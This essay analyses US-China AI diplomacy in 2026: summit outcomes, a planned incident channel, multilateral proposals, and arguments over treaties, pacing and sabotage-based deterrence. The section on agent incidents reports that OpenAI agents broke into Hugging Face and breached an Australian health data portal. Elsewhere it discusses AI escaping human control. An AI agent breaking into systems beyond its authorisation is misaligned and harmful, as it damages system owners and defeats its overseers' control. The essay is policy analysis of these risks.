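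Companies face their own commitment problem, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Their commercial interests also divide governments. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, describes a split in Trump's cabinet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, as Nvidia's former chief executive did, while Bessent takes a harder line. Beijing has to guess which of them will shape American policy in a year.

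### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments discussed AI at three presidential meetings in 2026. The table separates what they put in writing from what officials only said.

| Meeting | Published | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | By China: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Trump: the presidents discussed "guardrails" |
| Washington, September | By both: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Bessent, in November: the next talks should cover the testing of models before release |
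| Shenzhen, 19 November | By China: more coordination on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved |

The record for May comes only from the Chinese side. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a Chinese spokesman's statement that the presidents had agreed to the talks. The White House did not confirm it at the time, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

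September produced the firmest texts. According to The Tribune, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had spent about eight hours in New York preparing for the summit, partly on how to notify each other of AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the Chinese text refers to AI and the American one to "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. The difference in wording is harmless in a press release but would cause trouble in a treaty, because other proposals use the American term for the systems they would ban.

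Neither text defines an incident. Triolo expects the channel to cover agents that break into computers in the other country. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, includes deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents in research. These are very different duties, because a government might report an accident to reassure its rival but would be unlikely to report its own attack.

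China and the United States also seem to want different things from such talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that in earlier official talks on AI, China treated them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like talks on climate, while the United States treated them as specialised risk management. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. If Beijing sees an AI channel as a reward for good relations, it might stop using it during the kind of crisis the channel is meant for.

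The Shenzhen meeting produced less in writing than the American accounts suggest. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries part of the Chinese readout, in which Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention limits on military systems. Bessent described the military understanding on television the next day. Trump told reporters the same day that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details or date.

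TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor the military understanding. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether a commander may approve a whole operation once or must approve each strike. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity but is less well documented.

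### Whether the agreements are anticipatory

The military understanding comes closest to an early restriction. If neither country yet lets AI start major operations by itself, the understanding would restrict a use of AI before either country adopts it. So far, though, it is an American official's description of a conversation. If the two countries wrote it down and defined human involvement, it would become a narrow ban of the kind states have accepted before.

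The September agreement creates a regular meeting where governments could revise rules, but it contains no rules to revise, so it does not count as built-in adaptation. The incident channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed on a threshold and a timetable for reviewing it, but it would still only be a way to report danger, not to limit it.

The term "joint guardrails" is vague. VOA reports that Trump said in Shenzhen the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which makes a treaty with an international agency unlikely. A bilateral rule would be more consistent with that statement.

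### The call from 22 leaders

Days before the September summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. The signatories include leaders from Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Tribune, they propose that AI companies publish safety protocols and submit to mandatory testing and outside review. Governments would build common standards and tell each other about serious incidents. The UN would consider creating a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

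That last function is anticipatory in the sense of built-in adaptation, because it would prepare a response to systems that do not exist yet. But the call is a political declaration, and crossing the threshold would only trigger a meeting, without automatically restricting anything.

The best argument for a multilateral body is that an accident in California or Shenzhen could harm countries that had no say in the risk. A channel between the American and Chinese governments would not warn those countries. The Tribune also warns that the two governments could settle definitions between themselves and then present them to everyone else. A broader body might also be more stable, since its work could continue when relations between the two presidents worsen.

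The call is weaker without the countries that stayed out, which include India, South Korea, Japan and Britain as well as the two AI powers. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, Japanese ones supply essential chipmaking equipment and materials, and Britain has one of the most experienced government testing institutes. Without these countries, a coalition of middle powers has much less to bargain with, because it can't make access to their supplies or expertise depend on safety rules. India has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it, and anyone proposing a general limit on capability would have to answer that objection.

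American opposition may matter even more. In September a White House official said the United States would press members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (AiF, 2026, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*). *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quotes sources who already expected the summit to serve mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. A multilateral agreement there would be a surprise, though a few more details about the bilateral guardrails are possible.

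### The American case against a treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could quietly excuse its own. The treaty would then slow only the country in front. (Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the article's middle section, as the two disclose, but this argument is in the parts they wrote themselves.)

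This worries them because a rival that doesn't slow down could catch up. If one country leads by *L* months and slows to a fraction *v* of its normal speed while its rival continues at normal speed, the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. With the seven-month American lead that Finke assumed, slowing to half speed would let the rival catch up in 14 months.

Dodge and Hochberg's strongest historical point is that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to punish it. Even good verification is of little use if governments won't respond to what it finds. They add that arms control kept the United States from learning about weapons that a less scrupulous party went on studying.

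The record with Moscow is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg allow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet missiles. One banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, looked much like a permitted one, the SS-25, and Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The treaty gives Dodge and Hochberg some support, since the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. But it had worked for many years between governments that did not trust each other.

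Their alternative is to keep the technology from adversaries and develop it "as quickly as possible". This makes sense if the main danger is what China might do with powerful AI. It does much less to prevent an American company from losing control of its own system, and moving faster could make that more likely. Whether to accept their argument depends largely on which danger seems greater.

### Beijing's case against slowing down

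China has opposed American calls for a slowdown, which it should welcome if it wanted a treaty mainly to slow American companies. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt by the United States "to assert its technological dominance".

China has a reasonable case against a general pause, which would leave the United States ahead in chips and experience. The United States is also still making it harder for China to catch up. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese government could see a slowdown combined with export controls as an agreement to stay behind.

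Washington's sceptics and Beijing both think that restraint would help the other side, but they may be imagining different treaties. A treaty that stopped every developer where it is now would preserve the American lead, while one that capped everyone at the level of the best current models would let China catch up. Who loses depends on where the limit is set, so negotiators could in principle look for one that both sides could tolerate, for example by letting China close part of the gap, though they would need to agree on how large the gap is.

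At the White House in September, Xi proposed that China and the United States draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Cooperation would suit China because it is behind, but Chinese concern about safety could still be sincere. Xi had warned of a "loss of control" in June, and Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, has written that the danger of human extinction is growing daily.

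Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a grand agreement is the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She suggests sharing good practice in cybersecurity, keeping AI away from terrorists, and holding technical talks between lower-level officials. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. This avoids the commitment problem because neither country has to promise anything. But it can't produce limits that make sense for a country only if its rival adopts them too, and limits on frontier AI are probably of that kind.

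### Coordinated pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 12 September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also supports coordination.

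Their case is strong in one respect, because the people running the leading companies see new systems before anyone else and would lose money from a slowdown. Coordination would let a worried company slow down without losing the market to a less worried one. It would also need government help, since competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law.

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. By the formula above, a lead of 14 months instead of seven would let American companies work at half speed for 28 months before China caught up. Opponents of arms control also want a large lead, but they want to preserve it, whereas Amodei would use it to develop AI more cautiously.

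This makes his plan easier to defend in Washington but harder to offer to Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global governance. A Chinese official could fairly ask what China would get in return for limiting its pace while the plan tries to widen the American lead. The plan can start among American companies, but it needs an answer to that question before it can become an international limit.

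### Deterrence instead of a treaty

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Fujimoto and Benz summarise it as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate through AI. A state would hold back because it expected rivals to disable its project, perhaps with a cyberattack on its data centres.

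Threats are appealing because they don't require states to trust each other's promises. When power is about to shift, the state that would lose it has a strong reason to carry out its threat. A state can also threaten a country that won't join a treaty, which may be the country that matters most.

The threat of sabotage still has to be believable. Suppose a state thinks a rival's project has a 20% chance of giving the rival dominance, and that sabotage would prevent this but carries a 5% risk of war. Sabotage is then worthwhile if dominance would be more than a quarter as bad as war. A government facing a nuclear power might not be sure that dominance would be that bad, and the rival might doubt that the government would act. Each side also has to know how advanced the other's project is. A state that underestimates its rival's progress may act too late, and one that overestimates it may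 attack a harmless project. The states would therefore need much of the same information as treaty inspectors, but they would not have the inspectors' right to collect it.

Deterrence and treaties can support each other. With agreed thresholds, each government would know which projects the other considers intolerable, and a threat of sabotage would give both a reason to stay below the thresholds. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has become openly worried about the technology itself, writing in an essay on 22 November that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. Deterrence between states does not help if the system that escapes control belongs to a company that both governments thought was behaving well.

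### What has changed minds before

Frightening events have sometimes produced agreements quickly, though mostly narrow ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, and in August they signed the partial test ban, but neither agreement eliminated any warheads.

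The Chernobyl disaster is a closer parallel to an AI accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet officials made no public announcement until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. On 26 September states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. The duty applies when an accident has released, or may release, enough radioactive material across a border to matter for another state's safety. Drafters of an AI incident channel could also base the duty to notify on effects abroad, so that they would not have to list every way an AI agent might misbehave.

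The notification convention imposed no safety standards on reactors. States adopted a separate Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and even that left most details to national regulators. A shock can therefore lead governments to share information long before they will accept limits.

Leaders can also change course after years of scepticism. Ronald Reagan had opposed SALT II, the main arms control treaty of the late 1970s, but he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. His fear of nuclear war had grown, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was ready to accept inspections and give up more missiles than the United States did. These causes are difficult to separate, but a change on only one side would probably have achieved much less.

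### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 may have changed minds. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The 22 leaders cited such cases in their call. The US-China channel is also well suited to such incidents, since a government that found a foreign company's agents in its systems would need to know quickly whether it was under attack.

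Trump's language changed as well. In mid-September he dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Before the Washington summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". By 20 November he was promising joint guardrails.

The timing does not show that the incidents persuaded Trump. China had announced the dialogue in May, two months before the break-in, so the incidents cannot have started it. Trump was still rejecting the warnings two months after the break-in. When he spoke of guardrails, he was also facing growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also just shown that they opposed unchecked data centre construction. The incidents, the outages or the voters' opposition could each have changed his mind.

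The incidents most likely affected the content of the talks, by giving two governments, which had already agreed to meet, a specific problem to discuss. They have not visibly made either government more willing to accept a limit on its own AI. The situation resembles the months after Chernobyl, except that the duty to notify has yet to be worked out. For now, such a duty might fall mostly on the United States, since the known agents came from an American company.

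The same events strengthened opposing views in Congress. Some Democrats wanted to delay a recess in September to pass AI safeguards, but Speaker Mike Johnson replied that hasty rules would make the United States lose the race to China. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Republicans lost ground in that month's elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are signalling they will push for strict controls on chip exports once the new Congress meets in January. Democrats, who are more supportive of slowing AI down, may therefore also push for the measures that make Beijing most suspicious of a slowdown.
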